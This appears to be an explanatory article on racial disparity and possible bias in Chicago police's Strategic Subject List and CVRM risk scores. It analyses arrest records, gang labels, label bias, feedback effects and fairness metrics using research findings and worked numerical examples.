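Posadas's figures are still useful if "never arrested" is read as "no arrest of the kinds counted". Of the 127,524 people with no such arrest and no shooting injury, 70 percent scored above 250, the threshold Guglielmi had described, compared with 73 percent of everyone else in the file. So a record of serious arrests or a gunshot wound made almost no difference to whether a person passed the threshold. By contrast, of the 823 people who had no counted arrest but had been the victim of a shooting, battery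 or assault, 763 (93 percent) were above it.

### The police picture of gang members

The department had marked 64,947 people in the file, or 16.3 percent, as confirmed gang members, which leaves more than 330,000 without that label. A count that included associates would be higher, but the file looks quite unlike the list the district commander had in mind when guessing that about 95 percent of people with scores were gang members or associates.

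The gang label was a poor guide to violence. The Policing in Chicago Research Group found that 67.5 percent of those marked as gang-affiliated had no arrest in the file for a violent offense or unlawful use of a weapon, and 20.9 percent had no narcotics arrest either. Some gang members avoid arrest, so this does not prove that the labels were wrong, but the file gives little support to the idea that the list was a register of violent gang members.

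A regression in The New York Times, which compared people of similar age, found that a gang label had hardly any effect on the score. Posadas found 1,551 people who had a gang label but no counted arrest or shooting injury, and 85 percent of them scored above 250, compared with 70 percent of all people with no such arrest or injury. That difference may reflect age, since 60.7 percent of people with gang labels were under 30, compared with 45 percent of the whole file.

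Police announcements may have encouraged the misunderstanding. After large raids, the department regularly reported how many of the people arrested were on the list, including a total of 280 for four gang raids in 2016 (Chicago magazine). Since anyone arrested in the previous four years had a score when IIT last calculated them, these figures mostly showed that the police had arrested the same people before.

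### The racial makeup of the file

Black people made up about 30 percent of Chicago's residents and 52 percent of the people scored.

| Group | Black | Latino | Male | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the file | 52% | 25% | 76% | 45% |
| People marked as gang-affiliated | 74.5% | 21.4% | 96.9% | 60.7% |

The Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that the scored population mirrored the city's arrests, but this does not explain who got a high score.

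Chicago magazine found that 56 percent of the city's Black men aged 20 to 29 had a score. It counted people by race, sex and age, and left out those whose last listed police district was a code for addresses outside Chicago. The figure measures the share of young Black men whom the police had arrested within four years. The magazine took it to mean that 56 percent were considered at risk of taking part in violence, but a score could also mean that someone's risk was extremely low.

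The Policing in Chicago Research Group estimated that 73 percent of Black men and boys aged 10 to 29 in West Garfield Park, on the West Side, were in the file, compared with 46 percent citywide. These percentages are approximate because they come from dividing police counts by census counts. People move or die, and the census misses some residents. The group noted that in some areas the file had more young Black men than the census did.

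The disparity was much wider at the top of the scale. The Sun-Times reported that 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, according to the news organization The Markup (2021). Black men made up at most 52 percent of the whole file, so their share of the highest scorers was at least 33 percentage points greater. *Predictive Policing in Practice*, an undergraduate thesis (Cheng, 2025), also found that the list disproportionately flagged Black men under 20 as high-risk. The formula gave race no direct weight, so the difference must have come through factors correlated with race, such as age at arrest, shooting injuries and the records of co-arrestees.

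The Chicago researchers went further and said that the list led to the overpolicing of Black and Latino neighborhoods, as Chavis reported in *Report Says CPD Gang Database Targets Mostly Black, Latino Men*. The file cannot establish this because it doesn't record where police sent officers because of the scores. Chicago magazine found that the latest arrests of people with scores were concentrated in the areas where officers filled in the most contact cards. A list built from arrests could show this pattern whether or not it drew more officers to those areas.

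### Disparity and error

A disparity in who is scored, a disparity in scores and an error in scores are different findings, so these figures are not all evidence of the same thing. Invented numbers for two groups of equal size show how one can occur without another.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with a score | 300 | 100 |
| People rated high-risk | 60 | 10 |
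| High-risk people later involved in a shooting, case 1 | 18 | 3 |
| High-risk people later involved in a shooting, case 2 | 9 | 3 |

Group A has three times as many people with scores as Group B, which is a disparity in who is scored. Of those with scores, 20 percent of Group A and 10 percent of Group B are rated high-risk, which is a disparity in scores. You can't tell from either disparity whether the ratings are accurate. In case 1, 30 percent of the high-risk people in each group are later involved in a shooting, so a high-risk rating means the same thing for both groups. In case 2, the figures are 15 percent for Group A and 30 percent for Group B, so the model overestimated the risk in Group A.

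Chicago magazine's 56 percent figure describes a disparity in who was scored, while the Sun-Times' 85 percent figure describes a disparity in the scores themselves. Nobody demonstrated the kind of error described in case 2. Equal scores would not have ruled it out, because a model that gives two groups the same scores is wrong about at least one of them if their real risks differ.

A disparity can matter even when the scores are accurate, because the people police arrested most were also the most exposed to any misuse of the list.

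### Why the file could not settle the question of accuracy

Analysts cannot use the file to test whether the scores were accurate for Black people, white people or anyone else, because it does not record what happened after July 31, 2016. The New York Times counted about 2,250 people who were last a party to violence in 2016, but those events fell in the period that the scores already covered.

The same problem affects the most impressive result in Tan and colleagues' paper. They trained a separate model to predict who in the file had been a party to violence, and it ranked people who had been involved above people who had not in about 95 percent of pairs. But being shot counted as being a party to violence and was also one of the inputs, so the model could partly "predict" a shooting by reading it from the victim's record.

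That model also drew useful information from a group of facts that the police formula ignored, including race and sex. This raises doubt about Wernick's statement that people at the same risk got the same score whatever their race. If race helps to predict violence among people with identical inputs, a formula that ignores it will overestimate the risk for some groups and underestimate it for others. The paper did not discuss which groups those might be. Its outcomes came from the same years as its inputs, so its result is a reason to run a proper test, not a substitute for one.

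The recovered weights apply only to Version 5, because the inputs changed from version to version.

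## How arrest and conviction records can carry racial bias into a score

Arguments that Chicago's scores were racially biased usually start with criminal records. The last two versions counted arrests regardless of how the case ended, although some accounts mentioned convictions.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General thought that failing to separate arrests from convictions was inaccurate and unfair to people whose alleged offenses had not been proved in court. It argued that separating them would have lowered some people's scores or left them with no score.

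The point about accuracy is less certain, because a man can be innocent of an offense and still be in danger. If police arrest him after a street fight and prosecutors drop the case, the arrest may still be good evidence that somebody wants to hurt him. The inspector general took no position on whether an arrest alone predicts involvement in a shooting, and based its recommendation on the rights of the people scored.

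Counting only convictions would have met much of the objection about unproved acts. It would have done far less about race.

### From equal conduct to unequal scores

In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom carry illegal drugs. Over a year, police randomly search 100 people in Group A and 300 in Group B. They arrest everyone they find with drugs, which is one in five of those they search. They arrest another one in 20 by mistake, for example over pills that turn out to be prescribed. Each arrest adds 10 points to a person's score.

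| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People carrying drugs | 200 | 200 |
| People searched | 100 | 300 |
| Arrests of people with drugs | 20 | 60 |
| Mistaken arrests | 5 | 15 |
| Points added across the group | 250 | 750 |
| Convictions, at 60% of arrests of people with drugs | 12 | 36 |
| Points added if only convictions count | 120 | 360 |

The groups behave identically, yet Group B gets three times as many points. Part of the gap comes from people who carry drugs but get no points because they are missing from the records. There are 180 of them in Group A and 140 in Group B.

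Now suppose that only convictions count and that the courts clear everyone arrested by mistake. The 20 mistaken arrests drop out, but the threefold gap remains because courts rule only on the cases that police bring them.

A three-to-one disparity in arrests is plausible for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite national figures in which Black people are 12.5 percent of illegal drug users and 29 percent of those arrested for drug offenses. By those figures, Black people have about 2.9 times as many drug arrests per user as everyone else. The comparison is rough because some of the arrests were for selling.

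Convictions would narrow the gap if courts rejected more of the cases against Group B, perhaps because officers had searched people illegally. If the conviction rate were 30 percent for Group B and 60 percent for Group A, Group B would have 18 convictions and Group A would have 12. Convictions would widen the gap if people in Group B pleaded guilty more often because they could not pay a lawyer or were waiting in jail. At a conviction rate of 80 percent, Group B would have 48 convictions, four times as many as Group A. Robert McDaniel, whom police visited in 2013, did not fight a marijuana charge because he could not afford to.

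It is hard to say which effect is more common. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that police arrest Black people for violent crimes at a much higher rate than white people, while courts convict them at a lower rate. That would suggest the racial gap narrows somewhat, but the arrest figures are from 2015 and the conviction figures from 2006. They also cite evidence of racial bias in convictions.

A drug arrest added little to a score in Version 5, and the CVRM no longer counted drug arrests as an input. They still mattered in Chicago because any arrest was enough to give someone a score. Both versions also counted weapons arrests, which can depend on whom police search for illegal guns.

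### Four routes into a score

With unequal recording, the same conduct ends up in police files more often for one group than another. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes how this affects individuals. Suppose two men have each sold drugs 20 times and face the same future risk. If police catch 5 percent of one man's sales and 15 percent of the other's, the first has one arrest and the second has three. At 10 points an arrest, the first man gets 10 points and the second gets 30 for the same conduct.

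Bias can also enter through proxies, inputs that stand in for race. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every input in common use has some correlation with race, so a correlation alone is weak evidence of a problem. The harm comes when a model gives an input weight because of the kind of people who tend to have it. If officers put gang labels mostly on Black men in dangerous areas, and the label itself made no difference to anyone's risk, a model without addresses would still give the label some weight because it helps to pick out those areas. A man with a gang label in a safe area would then get a higher score because other men with the label live in dangerous areas.

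Bias can also enter through the outcome the models are trained to predict. The models were supposed to forecast who would shoot someone, but the records show only whom police arrested for a shooting. If police are more likely to arrest the shooter in some cases than in others, training on those arrests builds that difference into the weights of all the inputs.

Finally, a high score may bring more police contact, which may lead to more arrests and so a higher score next time. This feedback can widen a racial gap that began in one of the other ways.

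### When the outcome is a police record

Statisticians call bias in the outcome a model is built to predict "label bias". *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when this bias is present, giving a model more information can make its forecasts worse.

A hypothetical case shows how arrest records can carry bias into a score. In each of two neighborhoods, half the residents commit one offense a year and half commit four, and these rates don't change. Police catch 10 percent of offenses in one neighborhood and 30 percent in the other. The comparison includes only people whom police arrested at least once last year.

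| People arrested last year | Lightly policed area | Heavily policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Share who commit four offenses a year | 77% | 72% |
| Average number of offenses next year | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Chance of an arrest next year | 29% | 63% |

In the heavily policed area, each offense is more likely to lead to an arrest, so the people with arrests include more who seldom offend. A model trained to predict arrests would use the neighborhood to rate people with arrests there more than twice as risky as people with arrests in the other area. Those ratings would be accurate for arrests but would rank the two areas in the wrong order for offenses. A model that ignored the neighborhood would predict offenses better.

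Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Let Y be the real behavior, Y′ the recorded stand-in for it, X the inputs already in the model and Z a possible extra input. When the prediction is linear in Z, developers should leave Z out if

sign of Cov(Y, Z | X) = −(sign of Cov(Y′, Z | X))

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The condition therefore covers cases where, among people with the same X, the extra input tends to rise with recorded offending but fall with real offending, or the reverse. If the records differ from real offending only by random noise, more information generally still helps.

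But developers can check only the half of the condition that involves the records. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied their idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, they had data on real rearrests but had to simulate the offenses, because nobody knows who committed undetected crimes.

Chicago's decision to leave out people's addresses fits this condition. But weapons and drug arrests also reflect how heavily police patrol an area, so they may have brought back some of the neighborhood information the developers left out. The predicted outcome was also better than arrests alone, because it included being shot, which hospitals must report. Chicago police solved few shootings, so victims probably made up most of the people who counted as parties to violence. If so, the arrests counted in the outcome had less influence on the weights, but the department never published how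 many people were victims and how many were arrested.

### Feedback between scores and arrests

Suppose two men each commit five offenses a year and police normally catch one in ten. One man's score is just above a cutoff, so officers watch him more closely and catch one in five. He can expect one arrest a year, while the other man can expect half an arrest. When the scores are next calculated, the man above the cutoff can expect to have a longer record, even though both men committed the same number of offenses.

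The evidence that this feedback loop operated in Chicago is incomplete. RAND's study of the pilot found more police contact cards for people on the list but no significant rise in arrests overall. Scores were also not recalculated between August 2016 and January 2019, so an extra arrest in that period could not raise anyone's SSL score, although the CVRM could later count it.

Research on feedback has mostly dealt with places. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, assigned 40 or 400 imaginary officers to Baltimore neighborhoods over 300 simulated days, using the city's real crime records. The chance of detecting a crime depended on the number of officers in the neighborhood, k:

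chance of detection = 1 − 0.5ᵏ

In the simulation, one officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime, two had 75 percent and three had 88 percent. Each day's detected crimes went into the data used to decide where officers would go the next day. In half of the settings, the simulation also added 40 percent of all crimes to the data, to represent those that residents reported.

The study compared PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will happen, with two versions of hot-spot policing, a simpler method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. Feedback appeared in both methods. PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest racial gap in how it allocated officers. But in six settings, the racial gap in its allocation of officers relative to crime grew over time.

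The direction of the bias depended on which crime records the researchers used. PredPol shifted officers toward Black neighborhoods when given only aggravated assaults, and mostly toward White neighborhoods when given all crimes. An earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, which Semsar and colleagues discuss, sent officers to minority and low-income neighborhoods.

These results can't be applied directly to a list of people. Sending a patrol officer to one neighborhood takes that officer away from another, so police detect more crime in the first and less in the second, but arresting one person on a list doesn't necessarily prevent the arrest of another. The simulation also assumed that the city's records contained every crime and that the presence of police did not deter any. It is good evidence that feedback can arise even with simple methods, and it shows the risk of guessing the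 racial direction of that feedback without local data.

### How exposed each Version 5 input was

The table covers unequal recording, proxies and feedback. A biased predicted outcome could affect every row, because it shapes the weights.

| Input | Unequal recording | Proxy for race | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the person was a shooting victim | Slight, because hospitals must report gunshot wounds | Possible, if one group suffers more shootings | Only if a police visit puts the person in danger |
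| Age at latest arrest | Yes, because police decide whom to arrest and when | Possible, if police arrest one group at younger ages | Runs in reverse: a new arrest lowers this part of the score |
| Times the person was a victim of aggravated battery or assault | Yes, because some victims do not report attacks | Possible, if one group suffers or reports more attacks | Fear of a higher score could discourage reports |
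| Trend in crime involvement | Depends on which incidents count | Possible, if policing of one group's areas has increased | Yes, closer watching can make a steady record seem to rise |
| Arrests for unlawful use of a weapon | High, because police find many guns by searching | Likely, if police search one group more | Yes |
| Arrests for violent offenses | Moderate, because a victim often starts the case | Possible | Yes, if officers look for suspects on the list |
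| Narcotics arrests | High, because there is often no victim to call the police | Likely, if police search one group more | Yes |
| Gang affiliation | High, because officers decide who gets the label | Likely: 74.5% of people with the label in the released file were Black | Yes, each contact is another chance to add the label |

Being shot is the input that depends least on police discretion, so a racial gap in it mostly reflects a difference in how often people of each race are shot. But even this input counted only for people who had been arrested.

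Gang labels and drug arrests were the inputs most open to bias, but they had little weight in Version 5. Age had the most influence on scores across the whole file, and it can also carry bias, though this is easy to overlook. If police tend to arrest boys in one neighborhood at 16 and send boys in another home to their parents, only the first group enters the file, and they enter it at the age that brings the highest scores.

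### Leaving race out of the formula

Wernick's team left out race and sex, and outside analysts confirmed that the Version 5 formula gave them no direct weight. A score can still carry racial bias, since the threefold gap in the drug example arose without anyone entering race into a model.

Leaving group membership out of a score's inputs can also make the score less accurate for members of that group. The clearest evidence concerns sex and comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to rate from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who treated a 7 the same way for everyone would therefore be too harsh on women. Wisconsin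 uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

Chicago's models did not use gender either. About a quarter of the people in the released file were not recorded as men. If women were less likely to be involved in shootings than men with the same record, the women's scores were too high.

Race could work similarly. The two drug sellers in the earlier example made the same number of sales, but one was arrested once and the other three times. If police treat the rest of each man's group the same way they treat him, a model that ignores group membership has to add the same number of points for every arrest, so it gives the second man the higher score. A model that included group membership could add 10 points per arrest in the first group and 3.3 in the second, which would give both men about 10 points.

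As Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, this correction depends on measuring the outcome accurately. If the model predicts who will be shot, its developers can measure how strongly an arrest predicts that danger in each group. If it predicts arrests by the same police force, uneven policing will make the uneven scores look accurate. Because the correction requires race as an input, Chicago's ban on using race blocked one of the most direct remedies for unequal recording. Developers can instead remove the worst inputs, as Wernick did with narcotics arrests, but this may remove useful information as well as bias.

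US constitutional law favors the race-blind approach. The equal protection clause of the Fourteenth Amendment prohibits intentional discrimination by government, and under Washington v. Davis (1976) unequal effects alone do not prove a violation. Someone who challenged the use of arrest counts would have to show that the police chose them with a discriminatory purpose. A formula that openly used race would face much tougher review, because the city would have to show that using race served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel cited some race-conscious college admissions as lawful, but the Supreme Court ruled against such programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai draw on the law professor Deborah Hellman to argue that developers may still use race to decide which other inputs to include. Some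 statutes, such as the Illinois Civil Rights Act, also cover unequal effects.

### Calibration, error rates and ranking

Researchers can test whether a score treats groups equally by comparing its calibration, error rates or ranking accuracy across groups. A score is calibrated across groups if a given score means the same risk in each. The false positive rate is the share of people not involved in a shooting whom the model had flagged as high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of those involved whom it had not flagged. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was involved had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. It is 50 percent for a model that guesses at random and 100 percent for a perfect one.

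These measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that is later involved. The base rates in this invented example are 10 and 5 percent.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later involved in a shooting | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 180 | 90 |
| Flagged and later involved | 60 | 30 |
| Share of flags that were right | 33% | 33% |
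| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, counting ties as half | 73% | 77% |

In both groups, one in three flagged people is later involved in a shooting, and the model misses the same share of the people who are later involved. But among people who will never be involved, those in Group C are twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group D. The model is also not fully calibrated, because 4.9 percent of unflagged people in Group C are later involved, compared with 2.2 percent in Group D.

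The difference in false positives is a matter of arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relationship, where p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Group C this is 0.111 × 2 × 0.6, or 13.3 percent. For Group D the first term is 0.053, which gives 6.3 percent. To lower Group C's rate to Group D's without missing more people, the developers would have to cut Group C's wrong flags from 120 to 57. A flag would then be right 51 percent of the time in Group C and 33 percent in Group D, so it would indicate a higher risk in Group C.

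This conflict led to a well-known dispute over the COMPAS risk tool. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that a high rating was equally accurate for both races. Both were right. Chouldechova showed that the disparity arose because the ratings were equally accurate for both races while recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

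Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader version. They required scores to be calibrated in each group and the average score to be equal across groups, both among people who have the outcome and among those who do not. A method can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The result applies to human judgment as well as formulas.

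Equal ranking is easier to achieve, but it doesn't rule out unequal error rates. A model that Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted to the Broward County data ranked Black and white defendants almost equally well, at 76 and 75 percent, but its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Calibration is also a limited safeguard. In their example, a bank judges applicants only by ZIP code. Its scores could be calibrated by race, and the bank could still deny loans to reliable Black borrowers who live in areas where many people default.

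*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) leaves the choice between these measures to the people affected and the officials responsible. In Chicago, that choice would have depended on what a flag led to. False positives harmed people if a flag led to a harsher charge, but if it led to a job offer or counseling, the people the model missed lost out. A Custom Notification could involve both, so no single measure would have covered it.

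### If the groups really differ in risk

Unequal scores between groups may be accurate. If members of one group are more likely to be shot, an accurate forecast will give them higher scores on average, and forcing the groups' scores to match would hide that danger from people trying to help. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the fairest course is usually to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. They also argue that group differences in error rates often reflect differences in risk more than discrimination.

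They also think arrests for violence are better evidence than arrests for drugs. They cite the criminologists Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who found that the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offenses was in line with victims' descriptions of offenders and with offenders' own reports. If that holds for shootings, even the weaker half of the outcome Chicago predicted, arrests for shootings, may have been reasonably sound.

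Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute much of this. They argue that correcting racial disparities seems to reduce accuracy only because researchers measure accuracy against arrests. In the COMPAS data, they found that Black people's risk scores were 12 to 19 percent higher than those of other people with similar characteristics. When they trained a common type of model on the data, the racial disparity grew by about a fifth.

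They also reject the idea that criminal history is a race-neutral fact. An earlier study of a federal probation tool had traced 66 percent of the racial difference in scores to criminal history and concluded that bias was unlikely. The drug example shows why that does not follow. The whole gap between Groups A and B lies in the number of arrests, so comparing people with the same number of arrests would show no gap. But the 66 percent figure does not prove bias either, because it would be the same if the difference in records reflected a real difference in conduct.

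Their case is weaker for Chicago than for COMPAS. They write that the SSL predicted arrests instead of gun violence, but the RAND study they cite did not test the model's accuracy, and its result rested on nine arrests. More importantly, the Chicago models also predicted who would be shot, and unequal policing cannot create false records of gunshot victims. Their criticism still applies to arrests, though they concede that an adjustment for bias could be too large or too small. To find the right adjustment for Chicago, researchers would need to know who committed the many shootings that police never solved.

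## How far Chicago's police records were racially skewed

Black Chicagoans were overrepresented in nearly every kind of police record used to calculate the scores, though the reasons varied. Policing caused much of the gap in drug arrests, while the gap in shooting injuries almost entirely reflected who got shot. The evidence on weapons arrests, arrests for violence and gang labels is less clear. It is also mostly indirect, because researchers have studied stops, searches and the use of force more closely than the arrest counts used in the models.

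### The Justice Department's investigation

The Department of Justice began investigating the Chicago police in December 2015, shortly after the release of the video of Laquan McDonald's death, and reported in January 2017. It concluded that officers had a pattern of using unreasonable force, in violation of the Fourth Amendment. Its formal finding did not cover racial bias in stops or arrests, but it faulted the city for failing to deal with officers' racially discriminatory conduct.

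The report's best-known racial figures are also about force. Between January 2011 and April 2016, officers recorded using force against Black people 19,374 times and against white people 2,007 times, according to passages quoted in *'Recurrence' Of Brutal Racial Discrimination Detailed In DOJ Report* (Gossett, 2017). Each group made up about a third of the city's population.

According to WILL's *Shots In The Back, Children Tasered*, the report also described how officers sometimes arrested people for a minor offense or on a false pretext, then refused to release them until they said where guns were hidden. In another case, officers falsely claimed that a woman had attacked them, and their supervisors approved the force they had used until she produced surveillance video. A pretext arrest could be enough to give someone a score, and a false claim of an attack could add a violent offense to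 their record. These examples don't show how common such arrests were.

### What to compare the records with

The force figures are relative to population and don't account for differences in crime. WILL noted that Black and Latino communities had both more crime and more contact with police. Homicide rates are no better a baseline than population, because most police encounters have nothing to do with homicide, but they give a very different picture. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) gives 2019 homicide rates for Illinois of 69.8 per 100,000 Black men and 2.7 per 100,000 white men, a ratio of about 26 to 1. The ratio of almost 10 to 1 in the use of force would look low by comparison.

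The right comparison group would be everyone who broke the law the police were enforcing. Nobody can count those people, so researchers look for a substitute that the police do not control, such as drug use surveys or car crash records.

Comparing only people whom the police have already stopped can hide bias. Suppose officers stop 100 people in Group A and 100 in Group B on strong suspicion, and arrest 20 from each. They then stop another 100 people in Group B on almost no suspicion and arrest 5. Group B now has 25 arrests to Group A's 20, but only 12.5 percent of its stops led to arrest, compared with 20 percent for Group A. Looking only at the arrest rate would suggest that officers were more lenient with Group B. Dean Knox, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues described this problem in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020).

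### Street stops and traffic stops

Until 2016, the Chicago police stopped large numbers of pedestrians. In a 2015 report, the ACLU of Illinois counted more than 250,000 stops between May and August 2014 that did not lead to an arrest. Black people made up 72 percent of those stopped and 32 percent of the city's residents.

Officers then made far fewer of these stops and more traffic stops. Recorded investigatory stops, mostly of pedestrians, fell from 604,304 in 2015 to 108,826 in 2016. Traffic stops reported to the state rose from 85,835 in 2015 to 598,165 in 2019. Dispatch records, which include stops the police failed to report, show a smaller rise, from 390,192 to 894,495. Version 5 used arrests from August 2012 to July 2016, mostly from the years of mass street stops, while much of the CVRM's data came from the years when traffic stops were growing.

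These annual counts come from *Declaration of Dean Knox, Ph.D., in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (Knox, 2025), filed that December in a federal lawsuit against Chicago. The plaintiffs, five Black and Latino drivers, accuse the police of using traffic stops to target people by race. Knox's declaration is evidence for their side, and he charged $600 an hour for the work. He measured stops, searches and pat-downs but did not test for racial disparities in arrests.

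| What Knox measured | Police records | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for moving violations | 79.4% of drivers were Black or Latino | 66.2% of at-fault drivers in crashes | About twice the rate for white drivers |
| Stops for faulty equipment | 58.5% of drivers were Black | 26.4% of miles driven | 3.9 times as many stops per mile as other drivers |
| Stops over licenses or registration | 61.5% of drivers were Black | 26.4% of miles driven | 4.5 times as many stops per mile as other drivers |
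| Searches of Black drivers that found contraband | 28.7% | 34.6% for white drivers | 5.8 points lower |
| Pat-downs of Black people that found any weapon | 3.6% | 5.1% for white people | 1.6 points lower |
| Pat-downs of Black people that found a firearm | 2.9% | 2.4% for white people | Slightly higher |

The stop and search figures cover 2015 to 2024, and the pat-down figures start in 2016. Knox reports disparities of 2.9 and 3.5 times "more" for equipment and license stops, or 3.9 and 4.5 times as many.

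The crash comparison is the best of these because the police do not choose who crashes. However, Knox had to estimate the race of at-fault drivers from their surnames, while officers recorded the race they perceived. He asked the city for home addresses to improve the estimate but did not get them. The mileage comparison is weaker because nobody knows how many drivers of each race have a broken light or an expired plate, and people with less money may drive older cars. Knox acknowledges that the equipment figures do not prove bias.

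### Searches and weapons arrests

Officers found contraband less often when they searched Black drivers, which suggests they had weaker grounds for those searches. But success rates can differ even when officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose they search anyone who seems at least 20 percent likely to be carrying contraband. In one group, half the people who meet that standard are 20 percent likely to have it and half are 80 percent likely, so 50 percent of searches succeed. In another, three-quarters are 20 percent likely and the rest are 80 percent likely, so only 35 percent succeed. The rates could also be distorted if officers didn't record searches that found nothing.

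The model counted arrests for unlawful use of a weapon, many of which involve guns. Looking only at guns, Knox found no sign that officers applied a lower standard when deciding to pat down Black people, since pat-downs of Black people turned up firearms slightly more often than pat-downs of white people. He advises caution about the comparison because officers pat people down for all weapons, not just guns.

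However, equal success rates would not make the arrest counts fair if police searched one group far more than another. From 2015 to 2019, 60 percent of the drivers in traffic-stop searches were Black and 5.7 percent were white. Measuring the skew would require a reliable count of how many people of each race carry guns illegally in Chicago, and none exists.

Traffic stops also led to relatively few arrests. Knox's annual figures add up to about 34,000 such arrests between 2015 and 2018, while 313,513 people had a CVRM tier in March 2019. Even if each arrest was of a different person, traffic stops could account for only about one in nine of the people scored. The share could be higher if police failed to link some arrests to the stops that led to them.

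### Drug arrests

Surveys of drug use provide a comparison that does not depend on the police. In *The Grass Gap* (2011), Mick Dumke and Ben Joravsky of the Chicago Reader found that 78 percent of the people arrested for possessing small amounts of marijuana in Chicago were Black and 5 percent were white. Yet in a 2010 national survey cited by the American Civil Liberties Union, 14 percent of Black people and 12 percent of white people said they had used marijuana in the past year.

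If marijuana use in Chicago was similar to use nationally, police made about 13 times as many marijuana arrests per Black user as per white user. This is a rough estimate, partly because some people hide their drug use from surveys. Police can also more easily catch people who buy or smoke outdoors, and the arrests took place before August 2012, when Chicago began letting officers write tickets for small amounts. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a gap of that size.

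Convictions were even more unequal than arrests. The Reader found that 89 percent of the people convicted of low-level possession were Black, so a model that counted convictions instead of arrests would have widened the racial gap for this offense.

### Convictions built on planted drugs

Some people convicted of drug crimes in Chicago were innocent. In the 2000s Sergeant Ronald Watts led a police team at the Ida B. Wells Homes, a public housing project on the South Side where almost all the residents were Black. Watts and his officers demanded money from people there and planted drugs on some who refused to pay. Federal agents arrested Watts and another officer, Kallatt Mohammed, in 2012, after they stole money from an informant. Both pleaded guilty and went to prison.

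One resident, Ben Baker, testified in 2006 that Watts had framed him for refusing to pay a bribe. The judge believed the officers and sent Baker to prison. Watts's team had also arrested Baker with his partner, Clarissa Glenn, who pleaded guilty in return for probation. In 2016, after Baker had served about ten years, prosecutors dropped the case that had sent him to prison. Cook County courts have since thrown out more than 200 convictions connected to Watts's team, and in September 2025 the city council approved $90 million to settle 176 lawsuits.

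A model that counted only convictions would have treated Baker and Glenn as proven offenders. Glenn's record in particular would have looked reliable, because she had admitted the offense in court. A false arrest of two people together would also create a co-arrest link, the only kind of information that Version 1 used.

The team probably had little effect on Chicago's scores, because most of its arrests came before August 2012, when the data for the last SSL calculation began. One corrupt team is also not enough evidence to estimate how many other drug arrests were false. But the courts took about a decade to correct Baker's record, much longer than the four-year period of arrests used to decide who got a score.

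### Gang labels

The Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed the police department's gang records in 2019. Over the previous 20 years, officers had labeled 134,242 people as gang members on Gang Arrest Cards, forms they filled in when making an arrest. Black and Latino people made up 95 percent of them, according to the office's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's Gang Database*, compared with about two-thirds of the city's population. Thirteen of Chicago's 77 community areas, mostly on the South and West Sides, accounted for more than half of the cards.

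The gang labels in the data released with the scores showed almost the same imbalance.

There is no independent count of gang members to compare these figures with, and Chicago's gangs may well be mostly Black and Latino, so the 95 percent figure does not by itself prove that officers applied the label unfairly. The stronger criticism is that the department did too little to prevent or correct errors. It did not tell people that it had labeled them, had no process for them to contest the label, and did not regularly remove outdated entries. A man who left a gang at 19 could still have the label at 35. Because most of the people labeled were Black or Latino, most of the people harmed by these errors probably were too.

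### Arrests for violence

Skewed policing can also mean too few arrests. In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago built a model that divided the city into squares about 1,000 feet across and predicted crime in each a week in advance. They also found that a rise in crime led to more arrests in wealthier areas but fewer in poorer ones, according to the university's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance*.

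The researchers thought wealthy areas were drawing police resources away from poor ones. They looked at homicides, assaults, batteries and property crimes, and left out drug crimes and traffic stops because those records depend more on where police choose to enforce the law.

If that pattern held for violent crime alone, some violent people in poor neighborhoods had shorter arrest records than people who had done the same things in rich neighborhoods, so the scores for those in poor neighborhoods would have been too low. Many of Chicago's poorest areas are mostly Black, so the records for a mostly Black neighborhood could include too many arrests for drugs but too few for shootings.

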